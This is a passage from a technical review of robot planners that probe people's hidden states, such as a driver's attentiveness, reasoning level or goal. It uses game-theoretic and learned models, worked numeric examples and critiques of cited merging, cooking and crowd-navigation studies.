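The result also depends on the starting strategies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people swapping places in a narrow hallway, using 500 random starts. Most runs ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. Six runs did not converge, and five converged to odd solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other, although the objective functions penalised any distance under a metre. In a test with a wheeled robot and two walking people, the method found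 each new solution in under 50 milliseconds. One person made a sharp turn that the game model had not predicted, and the robot avoided them by replanning.

### Inferring which equilibrium people expect

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, use this sensitivity to the starting point to list the equilibria. They run the solver from many random starts and treat each distinct solution as a hypothesis about what people expect. When two players crossed paths, they found two equilibria, and whoever went first had a slightly lower cost. With three players they found eight, of which six were different orders of passing and two had everyone circling the middle, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

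At each time step, the robot updates every solution, predicts the next positions and gives more weight to the solutions that predicted well. It then plays its own part in the most probable equilibrium. In 100 simulated three-player encounters, this lowered every player's cost compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and the simulated people followed equilibria of the same game the robot was solving. With five players, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

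This planner infers the equilibrium but does not probe for it, so it got stuck behind an accommodating driver in Hu and Fisac's simulations.

### What the person assumes about the robot

A person may also make assumptions about the robot that are not part of any equilibrium. In their pedestrian-crossing example, Hu and Fisac give the person four possible modes. Applied to the merging table, the modes give these predictions:

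| What the person assumes | What the person does |
|---|---|
| The robot plays its part in an equilibrium | Yields or keeps going, depending on the equilibrium |
| The robot will do whatever is worst for the person | Yields |
| The robot will do whatever is best for the person | Keeps going |
| The robot is not there | Keeps going |

The last two modes give the same reaction here, so a single nudge could not separate them. They can differ in continuous traffic, because someone who expects the robot to act favourably still accounts for its position. In all four modes, the person's choice depends on an assumed robot action or on none, never on the robot's actual action. A probe therefore works only after it has changed the robot's position or speed, so the planner has to look several steps ahead to account for its benefit.

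A separate set of weights describes how much the person also pursues the robot's objective. Hu and Fisac gave the robot an initial probability of 0.25 for each mode and showed four simulated crossings with different hidden states. The robot quickly identified the hidden state and avoided a collision in all four, but four runs are too few to estimate an error rate.

### Limited-depth reasoning

In an equilibrium, each player predicts the other correctly, but in experiments people often deviate from equilibria systematically. One explanation is that they anticipate each other for only a step or two, as level-k models assume. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles. A level-1 driver responds as if other drivers were level-0, a level-2 driver as if they were level-1, and so on.

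In the merging table, a level-0 driver keeps going. A level-1 driver yields, because they think the robot will merge regardless. A level-2 driver keeps going, because they think the robot will yield. Each level gives one prediction, so the designer does not have to choose between equilibria. However, all of the predictions depend on the level-0 behaviour the designer chooses.

The quantal level-k model makes each of these responses noisily rational. Suppose drivers at level 1 and above have a β of 1 and think the robot does too. A level-1 driver then almost always yields, and a level-2 driver yields 12% of the time. If β is 0.1 instead, the level-1 driver yields 94% of the time and the level-2 driver 49%. Seeing the driver yield therefore multiplies the odds of level 1 over level 2 by about 8 when β is 1, but only by about 2 when β is 0.1. A robot that assumes the wrong β will be too confident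 or too doubtful about the driver's level, which is a reason to infer both β and the level.

### Probing for depth and rationality

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) built a game-theoretic planner for merging in *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States*. The hidden state consists of the human driver's reasoning level, up to 2, and a rationality coefficient of 0.5, 0.8 or 1. They compute the policy for each combination in advance on a grid of positions and speeds.

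On the road, the planner looks for a good sequence of eight actions, each lasting half a second. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences and concentrates on the most promising. Each simulation has four parts:

1. The planner adds an action to the sequence, leaving out any that would make the predicted risk of collision at that step 1 in 160 or more.
2. It draws a reaction from the policies of the possible driver types, weighted by the belief, and updates the belief.
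3. It adds up the task reward and a bonus for information gain.
4. At the end of the sequence, it adds an estimate of later rewards, assuming that the robot will reason one level deeper than the driver.

To keep the tree small, the planner scores fixed sequences of actions that do not branch on the driver's reactions. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and replans, eight times a second. A fixed sequence cannot use what the robot learns along the way, so Tian and colleagues have to add the bonus to make the robot probe at all. This makes the method explicit dual control. They scale the bonus by the entropy of the robot's belief, so it shrinks as the robot becomes sure of the driver's type. This limits pointless probing, but the bonus still doesn't depend on whether the information would change the robot's decision.

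In simulation, two level-1 drivers both held back and reached a deadlock, and two level-2 drivers could collide. With a level-1 driver, the planner nudged into the lane and merged sooner than a version that did not probe. With a level-2 driver, it nudged, detected an aggressive reaction and gave way. A leader-follower planner attempted a dangerous merge in the same situation because it assumed the driver would yield.

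The probing and non-probing versions both avoided collisions and deadlocks in more than 95% of simulations, whatever the driver's level and β, so the benefit of probing was mainly speed. The leader-follower planner did noticeably worse with level-2 drivers. However, the simulated drivers came from the same model that the probing and non-probing versions use, which puts a planner with a different model at a disadvantage.

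In a user study, ten people then controlled the other car's acceleration with a pedal, and each met each planner three times. Both planners with the level-k model were safer than the leader-follower one. The probing version lost some reward in the first few steps but made up for it by finishing sooner. It classified roughly 60% of the participants as level 1, and β = 0.8 fitted most of them best. There is no independent measure of a person's level, so the study cannot show whether these classifications were right. The β value also depends on the scale of the reward the planner assumed.

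Dai and colleagues extended the approach to busier traffic in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. In tests with one simulated driver of known level, the robot gave the correct level a probability above 0.5 in 85% to 87.5% of runs with the information bonus and about 81% without it. With two drivers, the bonus added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The robot therefore got much of its evidence about a driver's level from ordinary driving.

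In a separate test, the other cars followed a standard car-following model instead of level-k policies, and half were programmed to yield when the robot came close. With one other car, the bonus cut the average merging time from 7.0 to 5.5 seconds and the collision rate from 6% to 2%. The faster merging is encouraging because the planner's model of these drivers was wrong, but each collision rate comes from 50 runs, so the drop is from three crashes to one.

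### People who act so as to be understood

When a person and a robot share a goal, the person has a reason to make that goal obvious. A cook who knows that the robot is guessing the recipe could fetch the kale before the onion. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) models this with cooperative levels of reasoning, starting with a person who works as if alone. A literal robot interprets actions as if they came from such a person. A pedagogic person chooses actions knowing how the literal robot will interpret them, and a pragmatic robot interprets actions as coming from a pedagogic person.

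In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, with the person going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone working alone on A would place a block at the side, and someone working alone on B would be equally happy with either position. If the literal robot starts with a belief b in A and sees a block at the side, its new belief is at most

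2b / (1 + b)

This is an inference ceiling, because the belief can't exceed it, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, so the robot completes B whatever the person does.

A pedagogic person who wants B places the top block first, which loses nothing because B needs a top block anyway. The pragmatic robot can then take a block at the side as a sign of A, and its belief in A approaches 1 as the assumed rationality of the person grows. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when people can signal every goal without loss in this way, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal equilibrium.

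The results are mathematical and computational, with no human participants, and the benefit depends on people signalling. Suppose the initial belief in A is 0.2 and matches how often people want A. If people act pedagogically, the literal robot builds the wrong shape 20% of the time and the pragmatic robot never does. If people act as if alone, the literal robot is wrong 20% of the time, but the pragmatic robot is wrong 40% of the time because it misreads half the people who want B. A designer who is unsure whether people are signalling can include that in θ.

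### Fitting a game to recorded behaviour

The rewards in these games, expressed as costs, can be estimated by solving an inverse game, which means finding the costs for which the recorded behaviour of all the players is an equilibrium. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) describes three approaches. Early methods chose the costs that came closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for an equilibrium. Maximum-likelihood methods require those conditions to hold and choose the costs that make the recordings most probable. Bayesian methods produce a probability distribution over the costs, which suits a probing planner because it shows what the recordings leave uncertain.

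Every fit also depends on an assumed type of solution. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) gives separate methods for feedback equilibria, equilibria in which players fix their whole plans in advance, and cooperative solutions that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. The choice matters even in the one-step example. Suppose a merging human drifts 0.8 metres and the other driver brakes at 2.4 m/s². The designer wants to estimate how much weight the merging driver gives to matching the room available. If the merging driver was acting as a leader, the weight is 1, but a designer who assumes a Nash equilibrium would estimate 0.5 from the same data.

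Different costs can also produce exactly the same equilibrium. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2025) derives the full set of costs that fit a given feedback policy in a linear-quadratic game. For two cars, each with a two-dimensional position and two controls, the policy gives 10 equations per player at each time step, but the costs contain 16 unknowns even after duplicates are removed. The paper's algorithm picks one solution from the set. When the policy is estimated from recorded trajectories, halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many trajectories.

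Constraints add another ambiguity, because a driver might turn sharply either to reach a destination or to avoid another car. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that an active collision constraint acts like an extra term in the driver's cost, and gives a way to separate the constraint's effect from the driver's own cost when the constraint is known. This matters for probing because the constraint may stop applying when the robot moves, while the driver's destination stays the same.

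Multiple equilibria can also make it harder to infer drivers' preferences from recordings. A driver who keeps going after a nudge may care little about collisions, or may care a great deal and expect the robot to wait. If the designer pools recordings of both equilibria but fits the model as if there were only one, drivers who differ only in their expectations will appear to have odd or noisy preferences. It is safer to sort the recordings by who went first, or to infer the equilibrium and the preferences together.

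Fitting an equilibrium also assumes that the people in the recordings had reached one. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) reports experiments in which people reached equilibria with a machine that adapted to them. Two strangers at a merge have only a few seconds to adapt to each other, so the assumption is less justified there.

### Game-theoretic controllers on real hardware

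*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* compares Nash and leader-follower controllers at an intersection, in simulation and on one-tenth-scale cars. The controllers predict 1.5 seconds ahead, assuming each car holds a constant acceleration.

| Controllers and starting positions | Result on the physical cars |
|---|---|
| Nash, equal distances | Both cars stop and stay stopped |
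| Nash, one car 0.2 m closer | The cars cross in turn |
| One leader and one follower | The leader crosses and the follower yields |
| Two leaders | Collision |
| Two followers | Both cars yield |

Stopping forever is worse for both cars than either order of crossing. The controllers probably fail to account for this because they plan only 1.5 seconds ahead, and waiting has little disadvantage over that time.

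The paper attributes the collision between the two leaders to errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed, and describes the simulated version as safe because one car yielded. But its results table gives a minimum distance of 0.023 metres between the centres of the simulated cars, so they must have overlapped too. The conflicting roles may have been enough to cause a collision without any sensor error.

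The slowest decision took 0.76 milliseconds, well within the 10 available. But these controllers chose from a short list of accelerations and kept no belief about the other car, so a probing planner would need much more computation. The tests also involved no human drivers.

The deadlock resembles the one that stopped Google's car at the four-way stop. With the scale cars, a difference of 0.2 metres was enough to decide which went first, which suggests that inching forward could do the same. The movement would then select an equilibrium as well as reveal one, so a planner that treats the person's expectation as fixed would mispredict the effect of its own probe.

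## Learning the person's reactions from recorded behaviour

A designer can fit a neural network to recordings of how people move instead of deriving their reactions from rewards. The network can learn habits that nobody thought to write into a reward, and it needs no assumption about how rational people are or what they expect the robot to do. The weakness of this approach is that traffic recordings contain few probes, and most of those came from drivers who chose whom to probe.

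### Three kinds of learned model

Learned models differ in their inputs, which determine whether a planner can use them to choose a probe.

| Learned model | What it predicts | Can it support a probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from past motion | P(u_H \| x) | No, because the prediction is the same for every robot action |
| Forecast conditioned on the robot's plan | P(u_H \| x, u_R) | Not alone, because it predicts reactions but not what they reveal |
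| Policy conditioned on a hidden state | P(u_H \| x, u_R, θ) | Yes, if the robot's motion is among its inputs |

The planner in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* predicts the other vehicle's possible trajectories from past motion. For the first part of its horizon, it follows one plan that is safe under all of them, and it commits to a manoeuvre only once the vehicle's movement has shown which prediction was right. The paper calls this passive information gathering. Postponing the decision is useful, but the forecast gives the planner no basis for choosing a small movement that tests the other driver's reaction over simply waiting.

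*Multi-modal Integrated Prediction and Decision-making with Adaptive Interaction Modality Explorations* (2024) describes a network that forecasts the motion of the robot's car and the surrounding vehicles together. The planner feeds each forecast back into the network to build a tree of possible futures. Because the robot's motion is part of the forecast, the other vehicles' predicted reactions can differ from plan to plan.

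Even so, the planner can't use a forecast like this to work out what a reaction would reveal. A predicted 55% chance of braking after a nudge would be correct if attentive drivers braked 90% of the time and distracted ones 20%, but also if every driver braked 55% of the time. The nudge gives 0.40 bits of information in the first case and none in the second. The planner needs θ as an input to tell these cases apart.

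### From a forecast to a belief about intent

A multimodal forecast is a list of possible futures, or modes, each with a probability and usually a Gaussian spread. To turn it into a likelihood, the designer assigns every mode to an intent, such as yielding or keeping going. The likelihood of an observation z under intent i is then a weighted sum over that intent's modes:

L_i = Σ_k w_ik · N(z; μ_ik, Σ_ik)

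Here w_ik is the probability that a person with intent i carries it out in way k. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each intent by L_i and rescales.

For example, suppose a yielding driver either slows gently, by 1 m/s over the next second (probability 0.7), or brakes hard, by 3 m/s (probability 0.3). A driver who keeps going holds a steady speed. The speed change in each of these three modes has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the driver slows by 1 m/s, the likelihoods are 0.56 for yielding and 0.11 for keeping going, so the robot's belief that the driver is yielding rises from 0.5 to 0.84.

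Doing this with an off-the-shelf predictor can cause two problems. First, the predictor produces a new set of modes each time it runs, so the designer needs a fixed rule for labelling them, such as whether the trajectory leaves room for the robot's car. Second, the mode probabilities in a new forecast already account for the motion just observed. A planner that multiplies them by the likelihood of that motion counts the evidence twice, which in this example would give 0.96 instead of 0.84.

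### Reweighting a forecast by the robot's plan

Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning*, start from a forecast that ignores the robot and add the missing inputs afterwards. The predictor gives each mode k a probability p_k. The planner then multiplies this by the exponential of the reward that the mode would bring the other driver, given the robot's plan:

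P(k | u_R, θ) = p_k · exp(R_H(k, u_R; θ)) / Σ_j p_j · exp(R_H(j, u_R; θ))

The hidden state θ is a set of weights on keeping a target speed, staying away from the robot's car and holding a lane position. The response model is the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1 and the forecast as a starting point. It needs only a short list of trajectories per vehicle, so the planner doesn't have to solve a nested optimisation for each driver's best response.

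The forecast still has a lot of influence. In the noisy-rationality example, braking after a nudge was worth 2 units more than not braking to an attentive driver and 1 unit less to a distracted one. If the predictor gives braking and not braking equal probability, the reweighted probability of braking is 0.88 for the attentive driver and 0.27 for the distracted one, and the nudge gives 0.30 bits of information. If the predictor learned from ordinary traffic and gives braking a probability of only 0.02, the reweighted probabilities fall to 0.13 and 0.01, and the nudge gives 0.05 bits. Training a predictor on data in which people rarely brake for a nudge therefore makes the planner less likely to nudge. The opposite error can occur if the recordings already include people reacting to other cars, because the reward term then adds the same reaction a second time.

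The planner's learning term also differs from information gain. Gadginmath and colleagues compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one after each mode, then average over the modes with equal weight. Information gain weights each mode by its probability and takes the divergence in the other direction. The difference can reverse the choice of probe. For the same drivers at β = 4, the hard cut-in makes nearly everyone brake, and its true information gain is 0.01 bits, against 0.93 for the nudge. The equal-weight formula scores the cut-in at 6.7 bits and the nudge at 3.3, although there is only 1 bit to learn. The cut-in scores so high because the formula gives half the weight to a failure to brake, which almost never happens.

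The planner is meant to prevent the worst consequences by dropping the learning term for any mode whose risk exceeds a threshold. As printed, this limit would never apply, because the formula for risk multiplies a probability by a number no greater than 2, and the listed threshold is 5. An implementer would need to choose a new threshold.

The tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In 200 merges among three other vehicles, the probing planner got fully into the lane 98% of the time, compared with 82% for the same planner without probing and 62% for an existing planner that only limits the probability of collision. The average merge took 6.9 seconds with probing and 7.2 without. The paper says that the safety weight was zero in the version without probing, but this is probably a misprint for the information weight.

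An intersection test with seven vehicles tests robustness better, because MetaDrive's own controllers drove the other cars and did not follow the planner's reward model. The success rates there were 96%, 93% and 89%, so probing still helped, but much less. In a separate merge, one driver switched from defensive to aggressive after 7 seconds, and the planner detected the switch 0.7 seconds later. When the switch came after 2 seconds, the robot's car ended up only partly in the lane.

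The forecasts came from a hand-built method that combines constant speed with a tendency to return to the lane centre, so none of this tests a predictor that learned from people. Gadginmath and colleagues warn that popular driving datasets miss much of the range of human driving styles, and that predictors trained on them often fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Intents and modes set in advance

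Chakravarty and colleagues use the likelihood L_i above. The designer obtains the intents and modes offline, by clustering recorded demonstrations or from expert judgement. The likelihood is fixed and does not depend on the robot's action, yet their planner chooses the control meant to minimise the expected entropy of the next belief.

Any difference in expected entropy between controls must therefore come from whatever generates the imagined observations. In the simulations, the other drivers follow a published model of human merging that best responds to the robot's car. Chakravarty and colleagues say they built this model into their belief structure to generate reactions. If the planner also uses it to look ahead, different controls produce different observations, but the planner then predicts reactions with one model and interprets them with another.

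The merging example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the generator uses the original table, in which 90% of attentive and 20% of distracted drivers brake after a nudge, and 10% of each group brake if the robot stays in its lane. The fixed likelihood, however, gives braking a probability of 0.7 for attentive drivers and 0.2 for distracted ones, whatever the robot does.

| Robot's action | Correct information gain (bits) | Gain the planner computes (bits) | Average belief in "attentive" afterwards |
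|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The planner assigns little extra value to nudging, because it estimates that staying in lane would be nearly as informative. The fixed likelihood also treats not braking as a sign of distraction, even though most drivers don't brake when the robot stays in lane. As a result, the average belief drifts from 0.5 to 0.32 when the robot has learned nothing. A designer can detect this error by checking whether the average predicted belief equals the current one for every action, and can fix it by giving each mode a mean that depends on what the robot has just done.

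Two other details of the method affect probing. The entropy formula, as printed, adds up the uncertainty about modes within each intent without weighting it by the intent's probability. The planner can therefore be rewarded for learning how an aggressive driver would accelerate even after it has nearly ruled out that the driver is aggressive. The planner also computes a separate control for each mode and applies the average of these controls, weighted by the modes' probabilities. If the best control is to speed up for a yielding driver and brake for an aggressive one, averaging may make a robot that is unsure of the driver's intent do neither.

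In 500 simulated merges, the planner succeeded 96% of the time and took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 92% and 5.3 seconds for the method that Gadginmath and colleagues had developed. At an intersection without signals, the planner succeeded 94% of the time and their method 88%. However, the simulated drivers reacted deterministically to the robot's probes, which made their reactions much easier to interpret. Some runs still failed in dense, fast traffic, where the car had little room to probe and sometimes crashed after misjudging an aggressive driver.

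### Steering a cook towards a revealing choice

The cooking robot that Ghose and colleagues built has a model that depends on both the hidden state and the robot's behaviour. For each recipe g, a policy bank holds many ways of making the dish, and each policy gives the person's next action from the present state of the kitchen and the history so far. The likelihood of an action is its average probability over the policies in the bank:

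P(u_H | x, history, g) = (1/n_g) Σ_i π_g,i(u_H | x, history)

The robot's actions enter through the state, since fetching an ingredient changes what the cook has left to do.

Ghose and colleagues use the bank to define critical decision points, states where different goals imply different next actions. They add up the differences between the predicted action distributions for every pair of goals, and a state qualifies if the total exceeds a threshold. Differences between two ways of making the same dish don't count, because they don't help identify the goal. In the merging example, the difference in braking probability is 0.7 after a nudge and 0 in lane.

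To reach such states, the robot looks four actions ahead and scores each possible future on whether its own actions would be useful for many recipes and how much the cook's actions would change its belief. In simulation, using both criteria worked better than using either alone. A version that ignored the history and judged each state on its own needed 9.46 extra steps per meal, compared with 0.70 for the full method. It fetched combinations of items that no recipe needs, such as a glass and a mixing spoon. As printed, the paper's general algorithm minimises the disagreement between goals, which would steer the robot away from critical decision points, so an implementer would need to reverse the sign of that term.

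A program generated the action sequences used to train the neural network from hierarchical descriptions of the recipes, which specify which steps must come in order and which can come in any order. The 83.86% validation accuracy therefore measures how well the network recognises the program's sequences, and nobody knows yet how well it would recognise people's. Real cooks favour some orders over others. Suppose salt comes first in one of the ten possible orders for a stew and in one of the two for an oatmeal. If the model treats all orders as equally likely, seeing salt added first multiplies the odds of oatmeal over stew by 5. But if most people who make the stew start with salt, and only half of those who make the oatmeal do, then seeing salt first should count as evidence for stew.

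The network's output also needs a correction before a planner can use it as a likelihood. The output is the probability of each recipe given a series of actions, assuming all recipes are equally common, as they were in training. If the output is 0.6 for salad and 0.4 for stew, but the household makes stew four times as often, the correct belief in salad is 0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or 0.27.

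In the two case studies with a physical robot, the full method needed 1 extra step for a kale and tomato smoothie and 3 for a nut and chocolate parfait. The other methods needed between 7 and 10. The cook described each action aloud, so the robot did not have to recognise it by sight.

### A crowd model with personality as an input

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* applies a hidden-state policy to people walking in a crowd. The hidden state θ is a person's scores on three personality traits from the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. A neural network takes the person's position, velocity, goal and trait scores, along with the recent paths of everyone nearby, including the robot, and outputs the velocity the person will choose. A second network adjusts that velocity to avoid collisions.

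The researchers trained both networks on trajectories from a crowd simulator. Earlier work had used regression to link the simulator's settings to personality. The networks therefore imitate the simulator, and their connection to real people depends on that regression. Their advantage is speed, because one pass through a network replaces an optimisation for each person. Planning a step took 0.08 seconds with one person and 0.46 seconds with 30.

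After each movement, the robot compares the observed velocity with the network's prediction for each personality on a fixed list, and gives more weight to the personalities that match better. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which compares direction but ignores speed. If someone slows down for the robot without turning, the slowing therefore doesn't affect the weights. That may be tolerable in an open room, but a merging car that is trying to get another driver to slow down would miss that reaction.

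To plan, the robot samples possible paths, predicts how each person would react, and favours paths that would lower the entropy of its beliefs. It bases these predictions on an average person, using the mean of its beliefs, so it can overlook a path that two likely personalities would react to in opposite ways.

Across the simulations, probing cut the error in the personality estimates by 29.2% on average compared with passive observation, but cut the entropy by 79.9%. This gap suggests overconfidence. With five people in a ring-shaped corridor, the probing robot's average entropy fell to 0.003, which is almost complete certainty, but its error was only about 23% lower than the passive robot's. Some of the remaining error may come from rounding each person to the nearest personality on the list. When the simulated people followed the original simulator instead of the network, the robot could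 still separate shy from aggressive people but judged normal people to be more aggressive than they were.

In a study, 20 adults each filled in a personality questionnaire and then steered one figure through a simulated crowd that contained the robot. The robot's estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.47. It sorted 70% of participants correctly into an aggressive and a shy group, compared with the 55% it would have got right by putting everyone in the larger group. With so few people, that is weak evidence of accuracy. The robot also probed in every session, so the study can't show how much probing contributed. Four participants said that another figure had behaved unacceptably.

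### Why recorded nudges mislead

The networks in the cooking and crowd studies learned from simulated behaviour. Learning from real traffic raises a different problem, because people nudge mainly when they expect the other driver to yield. They may have seen that driver glance over, hesitate or ease off slightly, and a dataset of positions and speeds leaves out most of these cues.

Suppose half of drivers yield to a nudge with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.2, and 80% of the recorded nudges went to the more willing half. The recordings then show a yielding rate of

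P(yield | nudge) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

A robot that nudges whoever happens to be beside it would get

P(yield | do(nudge)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The expression do(nudge), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone imposes the nudge regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to one. The planner needs this interventional prediction, which is 0.55. The 0.76 is a conditional prediction, which describes what tends to happen when a nudge occurs. The two differ because of confounding, since the driver's willingness affects both whether a nudge happens and how it turns out. Confounding can also make the recordings understate how often people yield, as it would if they came mostly from impatient drivers forcing their way into closed gaps.

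The error can lead to large losses. Suppose the two halves are the attentive and distracted drivers in the merging example. A planner that takes its starting belief from the recorded nudges puts the probability that a driver is attentive at 0.8 instead of 0.5. It calculates that merging will gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, so it merges without probing, but merging actually loses an average of 10 points.

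A model conditioned on θ is less prone to this mistake. The recorded rates of 0.9 and 0.2 are right within each group, so the designer only has to take the starting belief from drivers in general. But θ rarely captures everything a nudging driver can see. Suppose half of attentive drivers are willing and yield 95% of the time, while the other half are reluctant and yield 50% of the time. An imposed nudge would succeed with 72.5% of attentive drivers. If 80% of the recorded nudges to attentive drivers went to willing ones, the recorded rate will be 86%. When a driver fails to yield, the robot's belief in "attentive" falls from 0.5 to 0.15 instead of 0.26, so the robot will mistake too many reluctant drivers for distracted ones.

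Adding the robot's plan as an input does not solve the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that a model can predict what follows an action without identifying how people would respond to an action nobody chose. A network that forecasts all vehicles jointly is especially prone to this error. In the recordings, cars that merged usually had room to do so. When the planner fixes its own trajectory as a merge, the network may therefore treat that plan as evidence that the other driver is yielding and that merging is safe.

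Madapathi (2026) argues in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that for the two kinds of prediction to coincide, the model must condition on the action and the full state, nothing unobserved may affect both the action and the outcome, and the data must cover the relevant states and actions. A designer can get closer to meeting these conditions by recording more of what the nudging driver could see, such as the other driver's head direction and small changes in speed before the nudge, and including it in x.

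Recorded driving data may contain too few examples of the reactions the planner needs to predict. Ma and colleagues note that safety-critical events make up a rapidly shrinking share of driving data as situations become more complex, and small reversible nudges are probably uncommon too. If attentive drivers yield to a nudge 90% of the time and distracted drivers 20%, estimating each rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 140 nudges of attentive drivers and 250 of distracted ones, for each kind of situation. The data must also show which drivers were attentive. A network trained on fewer examples will still output a probability, perhaps by extrapolating from full merges, and the planner can't tell from that probability alone how few examples support it.

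### Collecting reactions to imposed probes

The most direct remedy is to randomise whether the robot nudges in situations where a nudge would be safe. The designer then compares what people do with and without the nudge. Because the nudge can't depend on the driver's willingness, the conditional and interventional rates are equal. The cases without a nudge also show how people react when the robot stays in lane, which the planner needs just as much. The recordings that Sadigh and colleagues used for their 2016 simulator model have a similar advantage, because the automated cars followed precomputed routes that could not depend on how cooperative each driver was.

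A robot can nudge some drivers more often than others and still estimate the average yielding rate, provided it records each driver's probability of being nudged. Suppose it meets 1,000 drivers who look willing to yield and 1,000 who do not, with true yielding rates of 0.9 and 0.2. It nudges the willing-looking drivers with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. On average, it makes 1,000 nudges and 760 drivers yield, which gives the same misleading 76% as before. Dividing the number who yield in each group by that group's probability of a nudge gives 720 / 0.8 + 40 / 0.2 = 1,100 out of 2,000, or 55%. This correction, called inverse probability weighting, works only if every kind of driver has some chance of being nudged. It becomes unreliable when that chance is very small, because the estimate then depends heavily on a few drivers.

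The same problem affects a probing robot's own logs, because the robot nudges when its belief makes a nudge worthwhile. Retraining the response model on those logs reintroduces the confounding unless the designer has recorded the belief or the probability of each nudge.

Random nudges on public roads endanger people who never agreed to take part, so it makes sense to start in a driving simulator or on a closed track. There the designer can also assign the hidden state, for instance by giving some participants a phone task. The measured rates apply only to the situations and people in the trial. Ma and colleagues also suggest natural experiments, in which outside circumstances impose the action. For example, a lane that ends without much warning forces a car to nudge whoever is alongside. But the other driver may also see the lane ending and expect the nudge, which makes them more likely to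 yield than on an open road.

Randomised data can still produce a poor model. Madapathi trained several networks on synthetic systems of 10 or 20 variables. At each step, there was a 50% chance that a random variable was set to a random value. A planner then used each network to reject actions with unsafe consequences. Scores were scaled so that a planner using the true system would get 0 and a planner using a model in which actions change nothing would get 1. The best network, which modelled each observed variable separately from a small set of causes, scored 0.25 on the 10-variable systems. The same design scored 0.68 when it had to learn its own internal variables, because an action on an internal variable no longer matched the intended action in the world. This is a reason to give a probing car's network quantities such as drift, gap and speed as explicit inputs, so that it evaluates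 the same nudge the car will make.

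## How a wrong model distorts the value of a probe

The merging car's planner assumes that attentive drivers brake after 90% of nudges. Suppose they brake after only 50%, for example because half of them expect the robot to wait and so rarely brake. The planner's 20% figure for distracted drivers is correct, and so is its initial belief of 0.5 that the driver is attentive.

The table shows what can happen after a nudge. The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the robot assigns to the driver's true type. A higher score means the robot's belief is closer to the truth.

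| Driver and reaction | True probability | Robot's belief in the true type | Correct belief in the true type | Change in robot's log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, brakes | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.71 | +0.71 |
| Attentive, doesn't brake | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.38 | −2.17 |
| Distracted, brakes | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −1.46 |
| Distracted, doesn't brake | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.62 | +0.83 |

Weighting the last column by the true probabilities gives an average change of −0.18 bits, so this robot would have done better to ignore the reaction. The planner had predicted a gain of 0.40 bits, and a robot with the correct model would have gained 0.07 bits.

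The robot cannot detect the problem by checking how certain it has become. The entropy of its belief falls by 0.43 bits on average, slightly more than the planner predicted. Drivers brake less often than the model predicts, and the robot becomes more certain when a driver does not brake than when one does.

### Splitting the realised gain in two

Let b\*(θ | u_H) be the belief that the correct model would give after the reaction u_H, and b̂(θ | u_H) the belief that the robot's model gives. The realised gain is the average change in the log score over the drivers and reactions that really occur:

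realised gain = E[ log₂ b̂(θ | u_H) − log₂ b(θ) ]

Adding and subtracting log₂ b\*(θ | u_H) splits it into two averages:

realised gain = E[ log₂ b\*(θ | u_H) − log₂ b(θ) ] − E[ log₂ b\*(θ | u_H) − log₂ b̂(θ | u_H) ]

The first average is the true information gain of the nudge. The second is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of the robot's belief from the correct one, which is zero if the two beliefs always match and positive otherwise. The realised gain is the first minus the second, which in the example is 0.07 − 0.25 = −0.18 bits.

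If the starting belief matches the real mix of drivers, a robot that misreads reactions therefore always gains less than the true information, and it loses information whenever the divergence exceeds the true information. If the starting belief is wrong, the equation has an extra positive term, because even a poorly interpreted reaction can improve on a bad starting belief.

In *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, Catanach and Das (2023) call the realised gain the Expected Generalized Information Gain and note that it can be negative. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) proves a parallel result for prediction: a learner's expected error is the error of the best correctly specified learner plus the divergence between their predictions.

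The task payoff falls too. The robot merges if the driver brakes, so its average payoff is 0.25 × 10 − 0.10 × 30 = −0.5, instead of the 1.5 that the planner predicted. With the correct model, the belief after a brake would be 0.71, just short of the 0.75 needed to merge. The robot would wait whatever the driver did, so the nudge would be worth 0.

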